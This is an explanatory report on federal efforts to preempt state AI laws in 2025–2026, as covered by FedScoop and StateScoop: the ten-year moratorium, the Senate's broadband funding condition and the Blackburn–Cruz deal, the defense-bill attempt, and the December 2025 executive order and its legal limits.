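# FedScoop and StateScoop's coverage of the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

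## The two publications and the question of who may regulate AI

FedScoop and StateScoop are American trade publications about technology in government. FedScoop covers the federal government, and StateScoop covers states and cities. Goldy Kamali founded their parent company, Scoop News Group, which also publishes CyberScoop, DefenseScoop, EdScoop and AIScoop. FedScoop reports an audience of more than 7.1 million "unique engagements" a month and runs events where White House and agency officials meet academics and technology companies. Scoop News Group says StateScoop serves technology leaders in state and local government, such as the chief information officers who run a state's computer systems.

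Since May 2025, FedScoop and StateScoop have covered attempts in Washington to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. FedScoop has focused mostly on the White House. Its November 2025 article *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption* described a draft order that the publication had seen about three weeks before President Trump signed the final one. *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* followed in March 2026. StateScoop has focused mostly on the attorneys general, state legislators and technology officials affected by these attempts.

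The two publications divide their coverage only loosely. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* covers a vote in the US Senate, but the reporter's choice of sources marks it as a StateScoop article. Besides think-tank staff, the reporter spoke to Meredith Ward of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, who said the measure would have hurt state CIOs' efforts to deliver services and protect data. Articles in both outlets are short and mostly report who proposed what and who objected. Readers who want the exact wording of a bill or an order have to go to the legal text.

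### What federal preemption means

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this federal preemption, and they also use the term for a federal measure meant to override state law.

Suppose Ohio requires every chatbot to open with a notice that it is not human, and Congress then bars states from requiring notices on chatbots. Ohio would not have to repeal its law, but it could no longer fine a company for ignoring it. If Congress instead required a federal notice without mentioning the states, companies would usually have to obey both laws. A court would set the Ohio law aside only if obeying both were impossible, or if the Ohio law interfered with what Congress was trying to do.

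The Take It Down Act of 2025 is an example of the second situation. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) noted that the act has no preemption clause. The act also gives victims no right to sue, while some state laws do. So a federal rule on AI does not end state rules on the same subject unless Congress chooses to end them.

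### Three tools, and who holds them

The most direct way to override state AI laws is a federal statute, which only Congress can pass. A clear example is the House version of the 2025 moratorium, which proposed to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Baker McKenzie's *U.S. House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee Proposes Ban* quotes the operative text, which begins "No State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" and goes on to cover AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems.

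Federal agencies can sometimes override state law too, by issuing regulations, but only with power that Congress has already given them. The draft executive order that FedScoop saw directed the Federal Communications Commission to look into a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told the outlet that "Preemption is a question for Congress". Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* carried a blunter statement from him, which added "full stop". Hall is right that a president's order binds federal agencies and not state legislatures. Whether an agency already has the statutory power to preempt is a separate question, and the answer may differ by agency.

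A funding condition, unlike preemption, leaves the state law valid. Congress offers states money on certain terms, and a state that dislikes the terms can turn the money down and keep its law. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the condition clearly and bars it from threatening a loss so large that states have no real choice. The executive branch distributes the money and can withhold it only as far as the statute authorizing the grant allows.

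In the AI dispute, the federal money at stake has mostly come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states about $42 billion in grants to extend internet access. A broad AI liability bill in Missouri met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

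The effect is harder to find across the country. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, compared states' BEAD funding with their AI lawmaking. States that had enacted an AI law by July 1 had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD funding, compared with $920.9 million for states that had not. This is weak evidence either way on whether states with more to lose were more cautious, because California alone can reverse the pattern. Brennen expected California to legislate later in the year, and counting it among the states with AI laws changes the averages to $873.7 million and $779.6 million respectively. In June, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no indication from the White House that it had withheld money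 from any state.

The remaining tool is a lawsuit against a particular state law. The executive branch can bring one through the Justice Department, but a court decides it, and the government needs a legal ground, not just an objection that the law is unwise or expensive to follow. The draft order gave its proposed task force two grounds, that a state law unlawfully regulates commerce between states and that federal regulations already preempt it. Private parties can also sue, and were doing so before the federal government took an interest. Brookings recorded challenges to California's and Minnesota's laws on election deepfakes, which raise free-speech problems, and a federal judge blocked California's in 2024. Litigation is slow and addresses one law at a time, but it doesn't need a vote in Congress.

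### Why the states went first

The usual explanation for state AI laws is that Congress left a gap. Forty state attorneys general made this argument in a letter to congressional leaders, which StateScoop covered in *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*. They said AI is following the pattern of data privacy and social media, where a new technology caused harm, Congress did not act, and the problem fell to state legislatures by default. The attorneys general have a stake in this, since their offices enforce most of these laws, but people without that stake give much the same explanation. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, cited a Council of State Governments report that found AI advancing far faster than policy.

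Another reason is that states already regulated much of what AI affects. They have long overseen consumer protection, as Brennen points out, and they license professions and regulate insurers, so a legislature that restricts how a health insurer uses AI is extending work that states already do.

The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) objected that lawmakers had had little chance to study the costs and benefits of rules for so new a technology. This argument against legislating early applies to Congress as much as to Ohio, so it does not settle which level of government should regulate AI.

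### How many laws, and of what kinds

StateScoop reported in May 2025 that 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced AI legislation in that year's sessions, and that 26 states had adopted or enacted at least 75 measures. The figures came from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff. By March 20, 2026, NCSL's tracker listed more than 800 bills for the new year, from 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Free State Foundation. A later tally in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, which represents startups, put the session's total above 1,500 bills in 45 states.

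In the most recent full count of AI laws enacted in 2026, Brennen found 109 in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session, though, and more laws followed. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written in December for a technology trade association, lists several new California laws on chatbots and digital replicas.

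There is no agreed definition of an AI law, so published totals for 2025 range from 20 laws to 159. The low figure comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, which covered only bills that could affect private companies' AI. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) counted more broadly in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* used MultiState's broad tally. NCSL's own private-sector figure appears in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

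| Source of the 2025 count | What it covers | Introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | AI laws, with data-center laws counted separately | – | 159, in 46 states |
| MultiState, cited by the Institute for Family Studies | AI-related bills | 1,136 | 136 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI-related bills | more than 1,000 | roughly 100, in 38 states |
| NCSL, cited by IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | – |
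| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private-sector AI development or deployment | 210, in 42 states | 20, including bills passed but not yet signed |

The argument depends heavily on which bills and laws are counted. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills when he complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies answered that only 26 of the laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. Bills that die in committee impose no duties, so the smaller number is much closer to what a company must comply with. It still understates the burden, because laws accumulate from year to year and a single California law can affect most of the industry.

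The most common state AI laws deal with deepfakes and digital replicas, especially fake sexual images. More than half the states had such a law by May 2025. Election laws restrict deceptive AI-made material about candidates, and at least 16 states passed measures on AI in elections in 2024. Disclosure laws require businesses to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Chatbot laws add duties concerning self-harm and sexual content involving minors. They were the most active area in 2026, with 14 enacted by July. Other laws limit AI in a particular trade, such as health insurance, or regulate how state agencies use it.

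Two other kinds of state law attract most of the federal opposition. Laws on automated decisions try to prevent discrimination when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Colorado passed the broadest of these in 2024 and cut it back heavily in 2026, before other states had copied it. Frontier-model laws apply to the developers of the most capable AI systems. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois added a requirement for yearly outside audits in 2026.

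This does not include laws of general applicability, such as fraud law, which treat AI the same as other products or conduct. New Jersey's attorney general advised in January 2025 that the state's ban on discrimination covers decisions by automated tools just as it covers decisions by people. Proposals to preempt state AI laws usually include a promise to spare general laws, so whether a statute is preempted can depend on whether it counts as general.

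### The dispute

Supporters of preemption want one national standard. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* summarizes their argument that a "patchwork" of differing state rules, all of which a company must follow at once, slows the industry down and helps China. Engine gives the most concrete version of the argument, that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. The burden is real, but the rules differ less than "patchwork" suggests. Most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on the two that California and New York had passed the year before, and they differ most on age verification and parental supervision.

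Opponents object to removing state rules before a federal standard exists. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop after the Senate vote that he might have accepted preemption alongside a good federal law, but that removing state rules on the promise of one was "completely unreasonable".

Some opponents would object to preemption even if it came with federal rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has long opposed federal privacy laws that displace stronger state ones, and it applies the same reasoning to AI. It wants federal law to set a floor that states may build on, while most of industry wants a ceiling that states may not exceed. This difference was easy to overlook in 2025, when the moratorium offered no federal rules. It matters more for proposals like the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block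 unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026), which would both place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

### Main articles from the two outlets

- May 2025, StateScoop: *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*
- July 1, 2025, StateScoop: *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*
- November 2025, FedScoop: *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption*
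- November 19, 2025, StateScoop: *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*
- March 20, 2026, FedScoop: *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*

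## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The moratorium first appeared as about two pages of a 1,038-page budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House of Representatives passed 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the section in full. The section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, and barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

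The bill defined automated decision systems broadly, including any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That would cover an ordinary credit score, which few people would call AI.

The moratorium would have let states keep enforcing laws that made AI easier to deploy, any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. But the exceptions were poorly drafted. An "and" joined the exception for general laws to the one for laws that made AI easier to deploy, so read literally, the bill would have exempted a civil fraud statute only if the statute's main purpose was to promote AI. Supporters did not describe the exception that way, but a company fighting a state lawsuit could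 have argued for that reading.

The House vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium, because they were voting on the whole budget bill. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later admitted she had not known the moratorium was in it. Better evidence comes from the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Republicans defeated, 29 to 24, a Democratic amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*.

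A subcommittee of that committee held a hearing on AI regulation the day before the floor vote. *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) lists witnesses including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. Republicans attacked the European Union's AI Act and warned about Chinese competition. Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "big handout to Big Tech" in her opening statement and asked for a federal consumer protection law instead.

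### The letters from the states

StateScoop first covered the opposition in detail before the House vote, in its May article on the letter from 40 state attorneys general. StateScoop reported that the attorneys general argued Congress had left AI to the states by default, and objected that the bill offered no "regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" the state laws it would suspend. They also pointed out that it would disrupt existing laws in states led by both parties.

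The same article covered a letter from more than 140 civil rights and consumer groups, who wrote that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That was an overstatement, because the House text exempted criminal laws and was at least intended to exempt general ones. The groups argued more convincingly that state regulators often need transparency rules to find out how an AI system works, and that without them it is hard to prove a violation of even a general law, such as a ban on discrimination.

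The article's third source, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said her organization supports some state AI bills and opposes others, but objects to stopping states from acting at all. The article quotes no supporter of the moratorium and gives almost no explanation of why House Republicans wanted it.

In early June, more than 260 state legislators representing all 50 states sent a second letter, led by Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. According to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*, the legislators argued that states can respond to new technology faster than Congress can, and that a ten-year freeze would stop states from experimenting when experiments were most useful.

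This time StateScoop included the supporters' case, summarizing it in one sentence about fragmented rules and competition with China. It also quoted Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who wanted Congress to act "before the states get too far ahead". He said this at a hearing in March, before the moratorium existed, so the remark explains his support for a federal law more than his support for the moratorium.

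StateScoop's first article did not mention that an advocacy group had organized the legislators' letter. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported later in June that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had coordinated it. StateScoop also named the group in a later article, *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. The signatures are still evidence that the legislators opposed the moratorium, but the letter was less spontaneous than StateScoop's first article made it look.

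Seventeen Republican governors sent congressional leaders a letter on June 27 asking them to drop the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). It was probably the letter that mattered most to the Republican Senate. The signers included the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of the Senate majority leader and the House speaker.

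### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Most major bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits what the bill can contain. It bars provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, and provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then decides whether the objection is valid, with advice from the Senate parliamentarian. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

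The House ban was a poor fit for a budget bill because barring states from enforcing their AI laws neither spends nor raises money. The $500 million for federal computers did not change that. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single national rule, was unsure the ban could survive Senate procedure.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition, because deciding who may receive federal money is a budget matter. His text of June 5 offered states a new $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the provision later that month, which Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium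 for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called a surprise move.

The remaining question was how much money a state would lose by refusing. The new fund was to run through BEAD, the existing $42 billion broadband program, and Cruz called the fund optional. But *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (Center for American Progress, 2025) found that the June 25 draft attached the pause to all money under "this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute. Every state would have had to certify compliance, and the Commerce Department could have canceled grants it had already awarded. The Center opposed the moratorium, but the wording it quoted supports its reading. *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) had already found a similar power to take back grants in the June 5 text.

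The parliamentarian then asked for a rewrite. Pluribus News reported that she wanted clear wording that only the new $500 million was at stake. That fund had been in the Senate text from the start, although StateScoop later wrote as if Cruz had first tied the moratorium to the $42 billion and added the $500 million only after her request. The Center for American Progress said that Cruz's revised text of June 27 fixed nearly all the problems it had raised, and MacDonough approved the text.

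Even then, the Commerce Department could cancel a state's older BEAD grant too if the state accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cruz's office did not dispute this and said only that states were free to decline the money. The original program was about 85 times the size of the new fund, so a state that took a proportional share would have risked roughly $85 of existing money for each new dollar. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the commerce secretary could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did.

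### The compromise and the ELVIS Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the opponent Cruz tried hardest to win over. She had earlier proposed a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). On June 29 the two senators agreed to a five-year pause, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses.

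Blackburn's main concern in Tennessee was the ELVIS Act, a 2024 state law that protects everyone, including performers, against unauthorized imitation. If a company sells an app built to imitate a particular country singer and a user publishes a fake song made with it, the singer can sue both under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024). She can sue the user for knowingly publishing her voice without permission, and the company for knowingly distributing an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is to produce it.

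Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the moratorium did not cover laws of general applicability and so "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" the ELVIS Act. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, credited Cruz's revisions but wrote that the "broad definitions and broad preemption" still created too much risk for the act.

The House text exempted a requirement if a general law imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions. The singer's claim against the user passes that test fairly easily. The act defines a voice to include a simulation, so a human mimic who recorded the same fake song would be just as liable as someone who used AI. Her claim against the company is harder. The act does not mention AI here either, and it would apply equally to a non-AI device built to mimic her, but hardly any such devices exist. A court could decide that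 this part of the act, though worded generally, is aimed at AI in practice.

Another exemption might have applied to the ELVIS Act. The House text spared provisions that carry criminal penalties, and the law firm Alston & Bird says that violating the act is also a misdemeanor. The exemption might have protected prosecutions without protecting a singer's own lawsuit.

The compromise exempted general laws, including laws protecting a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness", the kind Blackburn wanted to save. To qualify, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the wording quoted in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this condition because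 AI companies would bear almost all of its burden. They thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to common law, the last item in the list of exempted laws, because common law is general by nature and rarely singles out AI.

Supporters read the compromise more generously. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that it only named examples of general laws that were already exempt. Arnold and Bullock's reading is more convincing, because the new words about burden must mean something, and they most naturally apply to a law that falls mainly on AI. The deal may therefore have protected the ELVIS Act less than the text it replaced did.

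The bill's wording supports Skrmetti more than Cruz. The rule against publishing a stolen voice would probably have survived. The rule against selling the tools was open to challenge in every version, so the word "unambiguously" was wrong. Under the Senate versions, Tennessee could have avoided the problem by turning down the new money. Arnold and Bullock thought that if Tennessee had accepted the money, companies could probably have sued the state themselves to stop it from enforcing the act.

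### The collapse and the vote

Blackburn withdrew from the deal after about a day, on Monday, June 30, saying that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". StateScoop noted that she gave Politico no fuller explanation. Her statement is at least consistent with the legal criticism from the day before. She also named two federal bills, on children's safety and on privacy, that she wanted Congress to pass before it blocked state laws.

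She then joined Cantwell, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. It passed 99–1 on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 later that day, and President Trump signed it on July 4.

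The 99–1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption, because supporters of the moratorium also voted to strike it, including Cruz, who had spent a month defending it. The week before, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had told Privacy Daily that she was "more interested in the moratorium" than in states' rights, and Chuck Grassley of Iowa had said he was leaning toward it.

By a rough count, the moratorium would have narrowly lost a straight vote in the Senate. If all 47 senators outside the Republican party voted to strike it, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had publicly opposed the moratorium, Privacy Daily counted Rand Paul of Kentucky as another opponent, and Collins sponsored the amendment, which would have brought the total to 52. A deal that satisfied Blackburn and one other Republican in this group could have saved the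 moratorium. Once the deal fell through, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to go on record for a losing cause that 17 governors of their own party had condemned.

StateScoop covered the negotiations in its report on the vote and accurately said in the subheading that the moratorium had lost virtually all support beforehand. It called Tillis "the sole holdout" but didn't say explicitly that Cruz had voted with the majority. It also described the result as a "slide into unpopularity", which fits the governors and the letter writers better than it fits Lummis or Grassley.

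### The arguments in StateScoop's report of the vote

StateScoop's report of the vote has the best balance of sources among its articles on the moratorium. It includes two named supporters, Daniel Castro and Howard Lutnick, as well as Eric Null, Meredith Ward and Blackburn.

Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology. He said that China and other rivals are pursuing "coordinated national strategies", and that the United States should not "shackle" its companies with a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Six state attorneys general had already told Senate leaders on June 23 that worries about a patchwork were overstated because states work together and build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). Neither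 side estimated what the differences between state laws cost. Castro's comparison with China is an odd argument for this bill, which would have suspended state rules without creating a national strategy.

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further on X the week before the vote, writing that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", and that national security required it. The bill contained no standard. The Center for American Progress pointed out that if the program was as optional as Cruz said, the bill could not end 50 sets of laws unless every state took the money. The security argument is more plausible for laws on advanced AI models than for most of what the moratorium covered. Cantwell's list of threatened laws included limits on rent-setting software and automated phone calls, which have little to do with the military.

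Null objected mainly to removing state laws before there was a federal standard, which he said would be "kneecapping the states". He thought any preemption should come after a federal standard had been written with the kind of public negotiation that went into earlier privacy bills.

The industry replied that Congress needed time. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group that has sued states over technology laws, told Pluribus News that a pause would give Congress "room to develop clear, consistent and nationwide policies". Startups also argued in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee staff, that complying with many state regimes on a tiny budget had become a barrier to entry. That is a reason to want uniform rules soon, but ten years without state enforcement would have weakened the pressure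 to write them, because companies that face no state rules have less reason to ask Congress for federal ones. Null's objection therefore holds up well, at least against a ten-year pause with no deadline for Congress to act.

Ward, speaking for the state chief information officers, did not explain how the provision would have hurt their work. One possibility comes from the House text, which exempted state purchasing rules that made AI easier to adopt but had no matching exception for rules that made agencies more careful. A state law requiring an agency to test an AI system before using it on benefit claims could have become unenforceable. The harm would have been limited, because the text did not require states to buy systems they distrusted.

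Null also told StateScoop that he expected to "see this language again". Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported the language and also expected it to return. "We’re still gonna work it," he said after the vote.

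## The defense-bill attempt and the executive order of December 2025

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a 28-page strategy for winning what it called the AI race. StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* focused on the plan's threat to cut "AI-related" federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules. None of the analysts StateScoop interviewed could clearly define "AI-related" funding. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the moratorium had at least been clear, but the plan set "an arbitrary standard" that could put any discretionary grant at risk.

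Hall named the BEAD broadband program as one example. By November, Quinlan was writing in StateScoop that the plan itself had proposed to revoke broadband money, which presented Hall's example as the administration's policy. FedScoop quoted the plan's threat but not the rest of the sentence. Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025) gives the whole sentence, which also promises not to interfere with "states’ rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The promise was vague, since the administration would decide which laws were prudent, but readers needed it to judge how far the threat went.

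### The defense bill

On November 17, 2025, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. President Trump backed the idea the next day on Truth Social. He wrote that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", and asked Congress to set one in the defense bill or a separate bill.

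StateScoop's November 19 article gave most of its space to opponents. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill" and said "we will block it". The threat was credible because the defense bill, unlike the summer's budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said the ban had nothing to do with defense and showed what technology companies' lobbying money was buying. He referred to reports of rising lobbying spending, but the article gives no figures. The article also wrongly names Cruz as the only senator who voted to keep the summer moratorium. That senator was Tillis.

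The attempt lasted about two weeks. Bellan's TechCrunch article *Another bid to block state AI regulation has failed…for now* (2025) reports that Scalise said on December 2 that Republican leaders would look for "other places" to put the measure. Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) counts this as the second time Congress rejected a moratorium. That fairly describes the outcome, but leaders dropped the ban before any floor vote, so there is no roll call to compare with July's 99–1 vote.

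### From the draft to the signed order

The White House had been working on an alternative that did not need Congress. FedScoop obtained a six-page draft order, marked "deliberative" and "predecisional", and summarized its main parts accurately. A White House official told FedScoop that discussion of possible orders was "speculation", the same answer Reuters got for an earlier report. FedScoop noted that the draft criticized laws in California and Colorado but did not say which laws or explain the criticism.

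California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed it in September 2025. The draft said the law rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not disadvantage protected groups. The draft warned that the law might force AI models "to produce false results".

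Trump signed the final order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11. Its structure is almost the same as the draft's.

| Part | Draft, November 2025 | Signed order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws criticized | California's SB 53 and Colorado's law | Colorado's law only |
| AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general creates it within 30 days to challenge state AI laws | Same deadline, but the target is laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy |
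| Commerce Department list | Names conflicting state laws within 90 days | Names "onerous" conflicting laws within 90 days, and may also name laws that promote innovation |
| BEAD | States with listed laws lose "non-deployment" funds, as far as federal law allows | Same, for states with listed "onerous" laws |
| Other discretionary grants | Agencies assess whether they can require states not to pass or enforce conflicting AI laws | Same, with the promise not to enforce lasting for the grant's performance period |
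| FCC | Considers a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | Same |
| FTC | Explains within 90 days when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | Same |
| Legislative recommendation | Calls for preemption, with no exemptions | Exempts child safety, most data-center rules, and state governments' own purchases and use of AI, with room for other topics |

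The exemptions were the biggest change from the leaked draft, which Moore & Van Allen, a law firm, also found more combative in tone. But the exemptions limit only the bill that White House officials were to recommend to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from attaching a condition to a grant.

### What an order can and cannot do

An executive order binds federal officials, not the states, so it can override state law only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. Trump's order did not purport to cancel any state law. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* made that point about the draft, and it also applies to the signed version, which directs officials to sue, publish, assess and recommend.

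Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized major outlets for reporting in headlines that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. StateScoop had come close to the same mistake in November, when it wrote that the administration was considering an order "to override state and local AI laws". FedScoop was more careful and described "several actions aimed at preempting those laws". The difference matters to companies because, as the law firm Baker Botts advised its clients, state laws stay enforceable unless a court blocks them, and getting an injunction could take months or years.

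### Interstate commerce

The order's main constitutional argument is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or excessively burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, a law that treats local and outside companies alike generally stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

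The idea had industry support before it reached the White House. Tech Policy Press noted that the draft resembled a recent policy paper from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

Another of the order's objections is that state laws "regulate beyond State borders". The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Much like a pork producer, an AI developer that dislikes a state's rules can make a separate version for that state, follow the state's rules everywhere, or stop selling there.

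SB 53 looks fairly safe on this ground. It applies to developers wherever they are based, and several of the largest are in California, so it is hard to portray as protection for local companies. It mainly requires developers to publish a document, which costs about the same no matter how many states use it. The burden would grow if other states required different documents, but that is a better argument for an act of Congress than for striking down California's law.

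A First Amendment challenge to SB 53 would be more promising, and the order told Commerce to look for laws that compel unconstitutional disclosures. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A safety framework is closer to a factual account of a company's own testing, so courts may be more lenient about requiring one. No ruling settles how much that difference protects SB 53.

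Colorado's original law imposed a heavier burden, because a developer in another state had to consider whether its customers' use of a product might cause discrimination in Colorado. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it, so complaints about the burden came from Colorado as well as Washington. Even so, states have fought discrimination in hiring and housing for decades, and a judge would have to find that the burden clearly outweighed the benefit of fighting discrimination.

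### Broadband money and agency rules

The BEAD condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. These funds total about $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* noted that the draft copied this idea from the failed moratorium.

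Congress must state a grant condition clearly, and the 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws. The administration could argue that the statute gives the Commerce Department discretion over leftover money. The Senate's vote in July doesn't disprove that, since a failed bill is weak evidence of what an older statute allows. But if existing law had plainly authorized the condition, Cruz would hardly have needed new legislation. The administration seems to recognize the problem, because the order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the law may allow very little.

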